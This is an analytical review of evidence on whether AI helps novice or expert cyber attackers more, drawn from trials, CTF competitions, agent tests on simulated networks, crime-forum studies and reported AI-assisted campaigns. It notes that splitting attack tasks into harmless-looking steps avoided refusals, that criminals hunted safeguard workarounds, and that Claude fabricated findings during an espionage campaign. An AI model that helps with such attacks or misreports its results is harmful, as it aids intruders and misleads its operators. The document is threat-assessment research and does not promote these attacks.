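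### Did AI raise novices to expert level?

Basque and colleagues conclude from the lack of a significant difference that novices with AI reached expert levels of understanding. With 24 people in each group, however, the study could have missed a substantial difference, so this result does not show that the groups were equal.

The study's own results suggest that a gap between novices and experts remained. When all 48 participants were ranked by understanding rate with AI, five of the top ten were novices, but so were nine of the bottom ten. If novices with AI had been as good as experts, nine or more of the bottom ten would be novices in only about one in 200 studies. That figure deserves some caution because the comparison was chosen after the results were known. Still, the results suggest that AI raised the novices' average while many of them continued to do badly.

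The difference between the groups' gains is also less certain than it looks, because Basque and colleagues tested each group's gain separately. The novices' gain had a p-value of 0.03. If the experts had gained nothing and both estimates were equally precise, the p-value for the difference between the groups would be about 0.12. The experts gained a little, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than that.

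The understanding rate also rewards people who stop early. Earning 2 points in 25 minutes gives the same rate as earning 6 points in 75 minutes, but only the second is close to a full solution. Novices stopped after about 70 minutes on average, though the research team had estimated that they would need up to two hours per program. A higher rate could mean that AI helped novices understand more, or that it helped them reach a shallow understanding sooner. An attacker who understands a program quickly but misses the flaw still can't exploit it.

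Self-reported skill is a smaller concern here than in many studies because Basque and colleagues checked it against performance. The experts reported an average of six years of reverse-engineering experience and the novices two. The experts also scored higher, averaging 4.79 points to the novices' 3.12. Basque and colleagues present these scores as a comparison of work without AI, but the scores match the averages over both programs, with and without AI. If they do include AI-assisted work, they may understate the difference in unaided skill. The check shows that the experts were better than these novices, but not how they compare with other professionals.

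Participants could read the code but couldn't run the program or use a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. These limits make the results harder to apply to real work, and they could have led the trial to overstate or understate how much AI helps experts compared with novices. Experts may have lost more than novices because they know how to use such tools, and AI could have made up for part of that loss. But with a full set of tools, experts might have tested the AI's suggestions quickly and gained more from the good ones.

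Participants who had often used AI for reverse engineering did not have significantly higher understanding rates than the others, although they asked for help less often, about 20 times per program compared with 35. This is only weak evidence that skill at using AI doesn't matter, partly because the researchers mainly recruited people who had already used AI for this work.

### What the three studies have in common

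The studies use "novice" and "expert" for quite different people.

| | Wan and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues | Basque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled group | 31 technical employees without security expertise | Novices | 24 people with about two years of reverse engineering |
| More skilled group | 31 offensive-security experts | Technical participants, some with a cybersecurity background | 24 people with about six years of reverse engineering |
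| Task | Two hacking challenges, an hour each | Three attack chains, with eight hours available | Two programs to explain, about 70 minutes each |
| Comparison | Same people, with AI always second | Different people, with and without AI | Same people, with AI for one program at random |
| Outcome | Phases completed | Easiest chain completed | Points of understanding per minute |
| Change with AI, less skilled | +22% | +18 percentage points | +98% |
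| Change with AI, more skilled | −6% | +5 percentage points | Slight increase |

RAND's technical participants were not expert attackers, and their backgrounds were closer to those of Meta's novices than to those of Meta's experts. RAND therefore compared people near the bottom of the skill range with people nearer the middle, while Meta compared people near the middle with people near the top. Basque and colleagues compared two groups that had both already learned a specialised skill. No study compared complete beginners with professional attackers on the same tasks.

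The direction of the results does not seem to depend on whether gains are measured in absolute or relative terms. In Meta's study, novices completed more phases with AI and experts completed fewer, so novices benefited more by any measure. RAND's novices gained more percentage points than technical participants, and they would also have gained more in relative terms if they completed the chain less often when neither group had AI. In the reverse-engineering study, novices gained more both in points per minute and as a percentage.

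Novices appeared to gain more from AI in all three studies, but this agreement adds only a little support for skill levelling. If AI helped both groups equally, chance would produce that pattern one time in eight. Practice may explain Meta's result, and chance would produce the same pattern in the other two studies one time in four.

All three studies also suggest that chat assistants help most at the beginning of a task. Meta's novices may have saved time on phases they could already complete, and RAND's novices gained most on the first questions. In the reverse-engineering study, people who asked all their questions about a function the first time they opened it had higher understanding rates than the rest. That result may partly reflect skill, because a skilled person can understand a function the first time and has less reason to return to it. But if assistants mainly help people get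 started, that would explain why experts gain less, since they rarely need that help.

The help may also have been larger in the reverse-engineering study because participants needed less skill to ask for it. Only 75 of their 1,517 uses of AI were typed questions. Most of the others were requests for a summary or a clearer name, and the software automatically sent the model the relevant code. Meta's novices had to describe their situation to the assistant and carry out its advice themselves. The reverse-engineering assistant was therefore closer to the one that suggested replies to support workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, where less skilled workers also gained most.

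Because RAND tested no expert attackers, the evidence about experts comes from the other two studies. Together they included 55 experts, who used models from 2024 or earlier on tasks that took about an hour.

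## What changes when operators direct agents?

There appears to be no published trial in which researchers randomly gave an agent to people with different levels of security skill, so it is unclear whether novices or experts gain more from directing one. The available evidence, from competitions, small studies and tests of stand-alone agents, suggests that security skill matters less to success as agents improve, at least on practice systems that nobody is defending.

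The closest randomised trial is RAND's, whose participants used AI models as chatbots. Tests of new models may leave out the operator. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the company's "Critical" level of cyber risk if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI assessed its GPT-6 Astra model with automated benchmarks and expert-driven assessments. A threshold like this concerns what a model can do alone, so a model can reach it without anyone learning whether novices or experts would gain more from using the model.

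### One competition, two readings

In November 2025, Hack The Box, which sells hacking exercises and training, held a three-day CTF called NeuroGrid. Teams either used AI agents under human oversight or were human-only. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the 120 AI-assisted and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges.

| Teams included, by final rank | Solve rate of AI-assisted teams relative to human-only teams | Speed advantage of AI-assisted teams |
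|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | 40–70%, given for "mid tiers" |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

People have read these results in opposite ways. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* emphasises that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams, which suggests that AI narrows skill gaps. The headline of IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) suggests that AI widens them. A later brief, Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, also concludes that AI "amplified prepared teams".

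The two readings rely on different columns of the table. Both could be correct, because a strong team that would have solved a challenge anyway can only save time, while a weak team can solve one it would otherwise have missed. But NeuroGrid is poor evidence for either pattern.

Teams chose whether to use AI. Setting up an agent for a competition takes some technical ability and commitment, so the AI-assisted teams may have been stronger from the start. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, compared with just over a quarter of the AI-assisted ones. Excluding the teams that solved nothing would reduce the overall ratio from 3.2 to about 2.0.

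Hack The Box also grouped teams by their final rank, which AI could change, so the top teams with AI and the top teams without it may not have had similar skill. If it calculated the percentiles separately for each kind of team, the top 5 per cent consisted of about 6 AI-assisted teams and 48 human-only ones. The tiers also overlap, and the first row, which Hack The Box labels "early career", includes every team, even the winners.

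Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a larger figure than comparing overall solve rates. Suppose 50 per cent of human-only teams and 60 per cent of AI-assisted teams solve one challenge, while 1 and 6 per cent solve another. The ratios are 1.2 and 6, which average 3.6, although AI-assisted teams solve only about 1.3 times as many challenges overall. Among NeuroGrid teams that solved at least one challenge, those with AI solved 27 per cent of the challenges and those without it solved 16 per cent, a ratio of about 1.7.

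The gap in percentage points can also grow while the ratio falls. Across all teams, the figures imply that AI-assisted teams solved about 20 per cent of challenges and human-only teams about 7, a gap of 12 points after rounding. If the top human-only teams solved half of the challenges, a ratio of 1.69 would mean a gap of about 35 points. Hack The Box published the ratios without the solve rates for each tier, so the percentage-point gaps could follow the opposite pattern to the ratios.

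The speed figures are median times among the teams that solved each challenge. If AI helped weak teams solve challenges they would otherwise have failed, their late finishes could make AI look slower in the lower tiers. Fast teams also have more time to collect points, so the top tier may contain the AI-assisted teams whose agents happened to work fastest.

Help Net Security reports that, among teams that solved challenges, AI-assisted teams were slightly slower on average. Both claims could be true if a few very slow AI-assisted teams raised the mean but hardly affected the median.

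AI-assisted teams had the higher solve rate in every tier, so the claim that AI "hinders rookies" goes beyond the data. The claim may come from Hack The Box's argument that AI creates a "productivity illusion" for junior staff, who solve more challenges without understanding the solutions. That is plausible, but solve rates and times do not measure understanding. Hack The Box also recommends that employers train staff in both security and AI, which may be sensible, but the company has a commercial interest in such training.

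The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. There were eight times as many human-only teams, and a larger group usually has a higher top score, so this gap does not show that the best humans do better without AI.

Strong teams seem to adopt agents more often. In another Hack The Box competition, in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75. Hack The Box warns that this does not prove agents caused the stronger performance. Only 4.2 per cent of the correct answers came from agent accounts, although human team members may also have used AI from their own accounts.

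### Security knowledge and AI experience

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study of how people worked with AI during a 24-hour university CTF with 17 new challenges. It included 41 of the 95 competitors, and the researchers analysed 2,299 chat messages from 38 people. Participants had an AI assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude models and could use security tools. It was somewhere between a chat assistant and an agent, because it was not meant to solve challenges by itself and participants submitted the answers.

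Before the competition, 80 per cent of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error. In practice, delegation was more common, and a typical participant delegated 38 per cent of the time. They usually pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this".

Even people with a lot of security and AI experience usually ran the AI's suggested commands immediately and pasted back the output, taking a median of 23 seconds. Participants rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the suggestions after reviewing them. The person who wrote the challenges examined some of the logs and thought users were often just passing messages between the AI and the computer. Operators who do this give the AI very little direction, whatever their security skill.

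Participants with more AI experience wrote better prompts. They used techniques such as working through a challenge in logical steps 66 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for less experienced AI users. They also succeeded at 62 per cent of their tasks, compared with 27 per cent. The AI made errors more often for people with little AI experience (42 per cent) than for experts (17 per cent). Less experienced AI users accounted for 91 per cent of the errors in which the AI's safeguards blocked a request. One had simply asked for a target's social security number.

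Tang and colleagues also compared people by what they reported about both kinds of experience.

| Security knowledge | AI experience | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 85% solved one challenge or none |
| Low | High | 91% solved several, and 64% had intermediate to high scores |
| High | Low | Two of three people solved one challenge or none |
| High | High | Generally the highest scores |

These results suggest that AI experience can make up for some missing security knowledge. But the percentages are hard to reconcile with the reported number of participants. The two groups with little security knowledge would need at least 24 people in total to produce them, while the reported total is 22. Different parts of the analysis may have used different cut-offs.

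Another problem is that the measure of AI experience counts how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI, so someone with a high count has practised security as well as AI use. This makes it harder to say which skill explains the good results.

The study's main limitation is that every participant had AI, so it shows who did well but not how much AI helped them. Participants with high AI experience might have scored above average even without AI.

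The logs show more clearly what security knowledge adds. Experts told the AI what they suspected and gave it relevant results from their own tests. For example, one high-scoring team told it about an apparently deliberate delay in a server's responses. On harder challenges, people with little security knowledge often gave the AI too little context and then kept working on an approach that could not succeed.

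Some of the weakest participants repeatedly asked the AI to solve the whole challenge again, which Tang and colleagues call "answer shopping". This worked 13 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for novices' tasks overall. The rate may be lower partly because people did this mainly on the challenges they found hardest. They also made the requests in the same conversation, so the AI could keep building on its earlier mistakes. More attempts help a novice most when each one starts in a new conversation.

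Other novices used the AI to learn. One participant with no security experience asked it for explanations and used what they learned in later requests. They solved several challenges and had the second-highest score among people with no experience. They said afterwards that their greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask.

### When an agent can work without its operator

Tang and colleagues also gave the same challenges to 12 stand-alone agents, which combined four agent systems with three Claude models. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points and would have placed second among the human teams. It solved 12 of the 17 challenges for $96.32 in model fees (listed elsewhere in the study as $95.32). The participants also had access to its model, Sonnet 4.5. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompts and missing context often held people back more than limits in the model's reasoning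 did.

The comparison was not quite equal, because the best agent was a specialised product with up to three attempts at each challenge, and the participants' assistant was less autonomous by design. Still, Claude Code, a general coding agent, would have come third with the same model, so many participants might have done better by starting an agent and leaving it alone than by working with the assistant.

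Switching to Haiku 3.5, a weaker model, cut the same specialised agent's score from 4,900 points to 1,100. A novice with a weak agent would therefore have had many failed runs to fix.

The agent's developers then returned to the five challenges it had failed, this time giving it hints. They solved two, which raised the score to 5,700 points and would have won the competition. In the rescue model, the agent's chance of succeeding alone is then 12/17, or 71 per cent, and the operators' rescue rate is 2/5, or 40 per cent:

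0.71 + 0.29 × 0.4 ≈ 0.82, or 14 of 17 challenges

This is the best available example of a rescue rate for skilled operators, but five challenges are far too few for a reliable estimate. The developers also knew their own agent unusually well, and the agent might have solved one of the challenges on another attempt without hints. No novices tried to rescue the same five runs, so it is unclear how much of the 40 per cent depended on security skill.

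In one of the two rescues, the agent kept trying to run a graphical program on a computer with no display. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the code. Supplying the file took only ordinary computing skill, but the two hints took some understanding of the problem.

RAND's 2026 follow-up came closer to removing the operator. Sperisen and colleagues tested Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge from RAND's earlier human trial, including the harder ones that people with chatbots had almost never solved. Each challenge took under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20.

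The prompts needed no security knowledge, and Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is a reasonable inference, but no novices took part. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves and could tell when a process had hung. A novice might write a worse prompt, or stop a run that was slow but working.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on the progress an earlier model had made on the same system, which saved time and money. Researchers comparing operators in a trial would need to reset the systems between attempts. Otherwise, a later participant could succeed partly because of what an earlier participant's agent had done.

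If novices can use such an agent as well as the researchers did, how much each group gains depends mainly on how well it does without the agent. Suppose the agent raises everyone's success rate to 100 per cent. On the harder challenges, where both novices and technical participants almost always failed, both groups would gain nearly 100 points. On an easier challenge that 20 per cent of novices and 40 per cent of technical participants could solve without the agent, novices would gain 80 points and technical participants 60. A very good agent therefore narrows the gap between novices and skilled people only on tasks that skilled people can sometimes do without it.

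### Studies with real novices

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows a novice who spent almost a year learning to hack with an agent. She was a computer science student who had taken one university course in security but had never tried a CTF, and she was also one of the two researchers. After practising on other challenges, she attempted five from an Austrian national competition using an agent system called CAI, mostly with models from 2024 and early 2025. Schachner and Wachter compared her results with those of 29 people who had tried the competition's challenges and answered a survey.

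| Challenge | Novice's time with the agent | Average time in the survey | Novice's attempts | Average attempts in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed (beginner) | 7 hours | 1.8 hours | 19 | 4.4 |
| Cyber-Gateway (easy) | 1 hour | 0.8 hours | 5 | 1.7 |
| Nokia (easy) | 1 hour | 2.3 hours | 5 | 2.7 |
| KDF_Dream (medium) | Unsolved after 10 hours | 3.3 hours | 20 | 2.3 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag (hard) | 4 hours | 7.7 hours | 10 | 5.0 |

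The novice solved four of the five challenges, including the hard one, but needed more attempts than average on all five. The beginner challenge took her longer than the hard one because the agent could not use a debugging tool properly and she had to do a calculation by hand. This suggests that a novice's success can depend on where the agent fails as well as on how hard the challenge is.

The study did not measure uplift, because the operator did not attempt similar challenges without the agent. She had worked in IT for about six years, so she was a novice only at hacking. The survey respondents are a rough comparison group, because they reported their own times, as few as four of them answered for some challenges, and many used AI in their own work.

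She also said the agent helped her get started. Before the study, she had found CTFs intimidating and did not know how to begin, and the agent gave her possible approaches and an order in which to try them. Aguirre and colleagues suggested that chat assistants gave novices similar help at the start of an attack. She said she could do beginner tasks alone by the end, although a year of practice could have had that effect even without AI.

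Che and colleagues tested a larger group, 38 novices who made 101 attempts at simplified attack tasks. Some had code written by AI models, while others had only the internet. People with the code completed 0.88 more steps on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks. In a second analysis, which combined the results task by task, a person with the code had about a 59 per cent chance of doing better than a person without it, but this result was not statistically significant.

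Among participants who did tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. Regression to the mean could explain this apparent skill levelling if Che and colleagues ranked people by their performance without the code. With a reliability of 0.53, the gap would shrink by 47 per cent even if the code helped nobody.

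The study also provides little evidence about directing agents, because participants received code and had no agent to carry out the attack. All of them were novices, including the top performers. But the study does show how people could get help from a model that refuses openly harmful requests. When the researchers divided each task into harmless-looking steps, the ten models they tested rarely refused.

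### A hardened network without an operator

In December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder test of stand-alone agents. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. AISI did not deliberately include a path for an attacker. The agents started with network access but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

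Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to withstand attacks for much longer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

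Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes how the agents went beyond known methods by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. A weaker agent might need an expert for these tasks. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but it noted that a person steering the agent could improve the results.

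On this network, the operator could add little to GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate. Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is consistent with a true rate as low as about 78 per cent, so an expert who rescued every failed run would add at most about 22 points. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, so a skilled operator would have had many chances to help. If experts could have rescued some of those runs and novices could not, experts would have outperformed novices with Sol but hardly at all with the newer models.

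Novices would gain more than experts from the newer models only if experts could sometimes take over the network without AI. AISI's results come from agents working alone, so they do not measure how often experts could do this.

Some conditions also made the test easier or less realistic. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a network configuration mistake gave the agents more initial access than it had intended. Some security features were off, and no security team was watching for the attack. AISI still called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", in a blog quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The agents still needed little from an operator in this setting, but the lack of a security team matters when applying the result to other settings.

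### Where operator skill may still count

Zero Energy did some of an attacker's work in advance by choosing the target, putting the agent inside or next to it, and setting a precise technical goal. A novice outside a trial would have to find a worthwhile target, get access to it and decide what to look for. An agent can help with these decisions too, but it may lack information about which company's data a buyer wants or which victim is likely to pay. Some of these decisions depend on knowledge of crime or business, so a security expert would not necessarily make them better than an experienced criminal with little technical skill.

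Operator skill probably matters more when defenders are active. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that Zero Energy gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An expert might stop an agent before it takes a step that would attract attention. In most CTFs, letting the agent take that step has no consequences for the operator.

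Separate tests also suggest that avoiding detection was a relative weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the model's average success rate was 100 per cent on short network-attack and vulnerability challenges, but only 52 per cent on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51 per cent on evasion, so evasion had barely improved, while other abilities had. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Its success in Zero Energy does not necessarily contradict this, because the two organisations used different targets and test conditions.

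Under the rescue model, an agent that fails 48 per cent of the time leaves much more room for expert amplification than one that fails 5 per cent of the time. Suppose experts succeed 20 points more often than novices without AI. With the first agent, experts gain more than novices if their rescue rate is at least 42 points higher. With the second, experts could not gain more even if they rescued every failed run and novices rescued none. These figures use Irregular's evasion score as a rough approximation of the agent's chance of success on a whole task.

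Judging results is also harder outside an exercise. In a CTF, finding the hidden string confirms success, and Zero Energy had a similarly clear goal. An intruder in a real network has to decide whether stolen files are genuine, complete and valuable. Kearns and colleagues describe picoCTF participants who failed at a simpler version of this task when they didn't notice that their agents had fabricated answers.

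*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ten professionals and seven agents on a live university network of about 8,000 computers. This setting is more realistic than a CTF and leaves more room for judgement. But the study compared professionals with agents, so it does not show how much the professionals would gain from directing an agent.

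Finally, a skilled operator may save money by stopping runs that are unlikely to succeed. The best agent in Tang and colleagues' competition spent an average of 20 cents on each cryptography challenge and solved all three. It spent about $11 on each of five miscellaneous challenges, more than half of its total cost, and solved only two. The saving matters little on a single target, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy cost $168, and a novice who can afford that can let the agent finish. An attacker who tried 1,000 networks at that price would spend $168,000, and would save much more by knowing which networks to skip.

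## Do real attackers show the same pattern as trial participants?

It is unclear whether less skilled attackers gain more from AI, as less skilled participants seemed to in the chat-assistant trials. On public cybercrime forums, skilled members report most of the benefit and beginners report little. Reports of real attacks describe both skilled and unskilled operators succeeding. The forum posts and attack reports don't measure uplift, but they suggest which trial results may not carry over to real attackers.

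### What members of cybercrime forums report

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 97,895 AI-related threads started on underground forums between November 2022 and December 2025. Of the 3,203 threads they read closely, a language model had selected 2,603 as likely to concern coding with AI, and the rest came from random samples. The random samples were important because the model's selection alone made AI coding look far more common on the forums than it was.

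Members who could already program said AI saved them time writing routine code and finding errors, often in lawful jobs or hobby projects. Beginners seemed to benefit much less. One member argued that people without basic coding knowledge can't tell which part of a program has broken, and will struggle even to ask the AI to fix it. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability, and no significant evidence that beginners succeeded with "Dark AI", chatbots sold as having no safeguards. The apparent makers of one admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

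This looks like expert amplification, and it fits the argument that users need skill to direct AI and catch its errors. But skilled members also have a reason to say that AI requires skill, because technical ability brings status on these forums. Hughes and colleagues interpret some of these claims as attempts to preserve the importance of technical ability. Experienced members also often mocked people who posted their attempts to build attack tools with AI, so beginners with modest successes may have kept quiet.

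Most of the threads also date from before agents were in wide use. The current version of the study extends to 10 July 2026 and covers 175,290 threads in total, with another 575 read closely. From January 2026 many members adopted Claude for coding, mostly to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Members discussed agents mainly for administrative work and running bots, so the study provides little evidence about beginners directing agents in attacks.

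Secrecy is a harder problem for the study, which covers only forums that anyone can join. It misses invitation-only groups and people who work alone, and a criminal with a profitable method has good reason to hide it. Hughes and colleagues reply that they found hardly any AI-based tools or guides for sale, and that people would be selling them if AI were making a real difference. This is a good argument about methods that are hard to copy, but it is weaker for commercial agents, which leave little for a middleman to sell. When forum members asked for AI-driven bots, others generally told them to use the legitimate companies' agents directly.

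### Why ready-made tools may leave novices little to gain

Beginners may report little benefit from AI because they could already carry out attacks without much skill. Criminals have long sold attack tools, and later whole services, that customers can use without understanding them. According to Hughes and colleagues, low-skilled members found AI coding tools less useful than these ready-made scripts.

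Ready-made tools reduce AI's uplift by raising the success rate without AI. In a hypothetical trial, AI raises novices' success from 10 to 40 per cent and experts' from 60 to 70 per cent. Outside the trial, novices can buy a tool that lets them succeed 35 per cent of the time without AI, and AI still takes them to 40 per cent. Their uplift is 5 points instead of 30. If experts already had good tools of their own, they still gain 10 points. The result is skill levelling in the trial but slight expert amplification outside it, even though success rates with AI are the same in both.

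The opposite could happen if AI helps novices use tools they could not operate before. If novices with both the tool and an agent succeeded 75 per cent of the time, their uplift would be 40 points, more than in the trial. Researchers could find out which happens by giving every trial participant, with or without AI, the kinds of tools that novices can already get.

### Three campaigns and their operators

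The best-documented case of a less skilled attacker comes from *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a post by Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group used at least two commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The firewalls had weak passwords and management pages open to the internet.

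AWS could study this attacker closely because the attacker had left plans, code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. AWS rated their skill as "low-to-medium". Their AI-written programs worked in the expected case but failed in unusual ones, and their notes recorded repeated failures. They could run standard tools, but they couldn't fix an attack that failed or adapt when a network differed from the AI's plan. In one case they gave the AI a victim's entire network layout and asked how to reach systems they couldn't access.

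The operator still chose what to attack and when to give up, and moved on to easier targets when they met good defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026) calls the operator "low-skilled", but someone who can run standard attack tools knows more than the complete beginners in some trials.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated but does not rate the operator's skill. The operator gave Claude a file of standing instructions with preferred methods and priorities for choosing targets. This suggests some security knowledge, although they could have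 copied the file or had an AI write it.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, seemed to see the case as an example of AI helping a skilled person. He said in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* that one sophisticated actor could now do what might once have taken a team of sophisticated actors.

Anthropic's accounts differ on how much this operator decided. In August 2025 it reported that Claude had made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. In November it wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop". The operator also had setbacks. Some early attempts to avoid security software failed, and Anthropic's reconstruction of one of Claude's summaries lists abandoned targets.

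*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic judged the group highly capable based on its resources, its coordination and the system it had built to divide attacks among many agents.

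Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from research to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding what data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could in principle supervise 24 such runs at once. Ide and Talamàs's model predicts this gain in scale for experts.

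Even so, Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check everything. Some of these errors, such as a password that doesn't work, would be obvious to a novice, but it takes more knowledge to catch others, as when Claude presented publicly available information as an important discovery.

### Why incidents cannot measure uplift

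To estimate uplift from these campaigns, researchers would need to know how well the same attackers would have done without AI. AWS believes the firewall campaign would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, but weak passwords and standard tools also made the attack fairly simple. If the same person could have compromised 400 firewalls with ordinary scripts, AI would account for only about 200 of the 600.

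Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) measures uplift in speed, scale and depth, but investigators have to guess what each attacker would have achieved without AI.

In the same report, Anthropic argues that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", citing a hacktivist, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator who each ran campaigns with multiple victims. CyberScoop (2026) reported this as AI removing the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. But failed attempts are mostly invisible, and Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and warns that they are not typical.

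Suppose 2,000 novices and 100 experts attack with AI, and 1 per cent of the novices and 20 per cent of the experts succeed. The experts are 20 times as likely to succeed, but investigators who see only the successful attacks will find 20 novices and 20 experts, and may conclude that skill no longer matters.

Investigators are also more likely to discover some successful attackers than others. AWS learned so much about the firewall attacker because of the exposed server, and a more careful person might have done the same damage unnoticed. Anthropic sees only people who use Claude, so it misses attackers who run their own models. Published cases may therefore include too many careless attackers and too few skilled ones.

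It is also difficult to judge skill from behaviour, because AI changes the behaviour. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a ransomware seller in Britain who seemed unable to write encryption code or solve technical problems without Claude, and a Russian-speaking developer who knew a lot about the inner workings of Windows but also relied heavily on Claude to write the code. A request for code therefore doesn't show whether the person could have written it themselves. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation.

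In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from the user's threat profile, the AI's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Assessed technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and so explained about 8 per cent of the variation. They conclude that the people who gained most from AI were not necessarily more skilled.

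This is weak evidence that skill doesn't matter, because the score measures risk instead of uplift and the skill ratings are uncertain. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation between the risk score and true skill would be about 0.4. The researchers also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may have excluded people who tried briefly and gave up.

Attackers used AI to develop tools or other capabilities in 69 per cent of the accounts, but to move through a victim's network in only 6.5 per cent. Most of the help therefore came early, as it did for novices in RAND's trial. The NCSC had expected little or no uplift for moving through networks in 2024. But the few who used AI for this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

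### How attackers differ from trial participants

Each difference between a trial and a real attack could favour either group.

| Difference | Typical trial | Real attack | Novices gain more than in the trial if | Experts gain more than in the trial if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | A fee or curiosity | Money, politics or state orders | Determined novices keep restarting failed runs | Novices no longer need AI to keep them motivated |
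| Time | Hours | Weeks or months | Novices use the time to learn or try again | Experts use it to build systems that run many agents |
| Ready-made tools | A fixed set | Anything they can buy or download | Agents help novices use tools they couldn't operate | The tools already do what AI would do for novices |
| Teamwork | Usually none | Partners, suppliers and customers | Skilled partners rescue novices' failed runs | AI replaces a team that a lone expert lacked |
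| Fear of detection | Little or none | Arrest, lost access or a banned account | Experts avoid commercial AI because it keeps records | Experts stop agents from taking conspicuous steps |

Motivation matters partly because AI systems refuse some requests, as they did in RAND's trial, and a criminal has more reason than a paid volunteer to keep trying. But persistence may not be enough, since Hughes and colleagues report that forum members have struggled since late 2024 to find safeguard workarounds that last more than a few days. If getting past refusals takes skill, experts will gain more from AI than novices.

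With more time, attackers can also try more targets, which a trial's success rate doesn't measure. Suppose a novice succeeds against 1 per cent of targets and an expert against 5 per cent, with or without AI. If AI lets each of them try 1,000 targets instead of 100, the novice's victims rise from 1 to 10 and the expert's from 5 to 50. A trial with one target per person would show no uplift for either, even though both would have ten times as many victims and the expert would have gained 45, compared with the novice's 9.

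When attackers divide the work, it is harder to tell whose skill matters. The espionage group apparently passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions, so the people directing the agents didn't need every skill themselves. The British seller charged $400 to $1,200 for ransomware packages made with Claude's help, so a buyer could benefit from Claude without using it.

Detection does more harm to an attacker who needs a particular victim. The firewall attacker could give up on a well-defended network and try the next one, so they lost little by being unable to adapt. A spy who wants one ministry's files may not get a second chance if a defender notices the agent. Novices may therefore do better than trials suggest when any victim will do. An expert's judgement matters more against a chosen target with active defenders.
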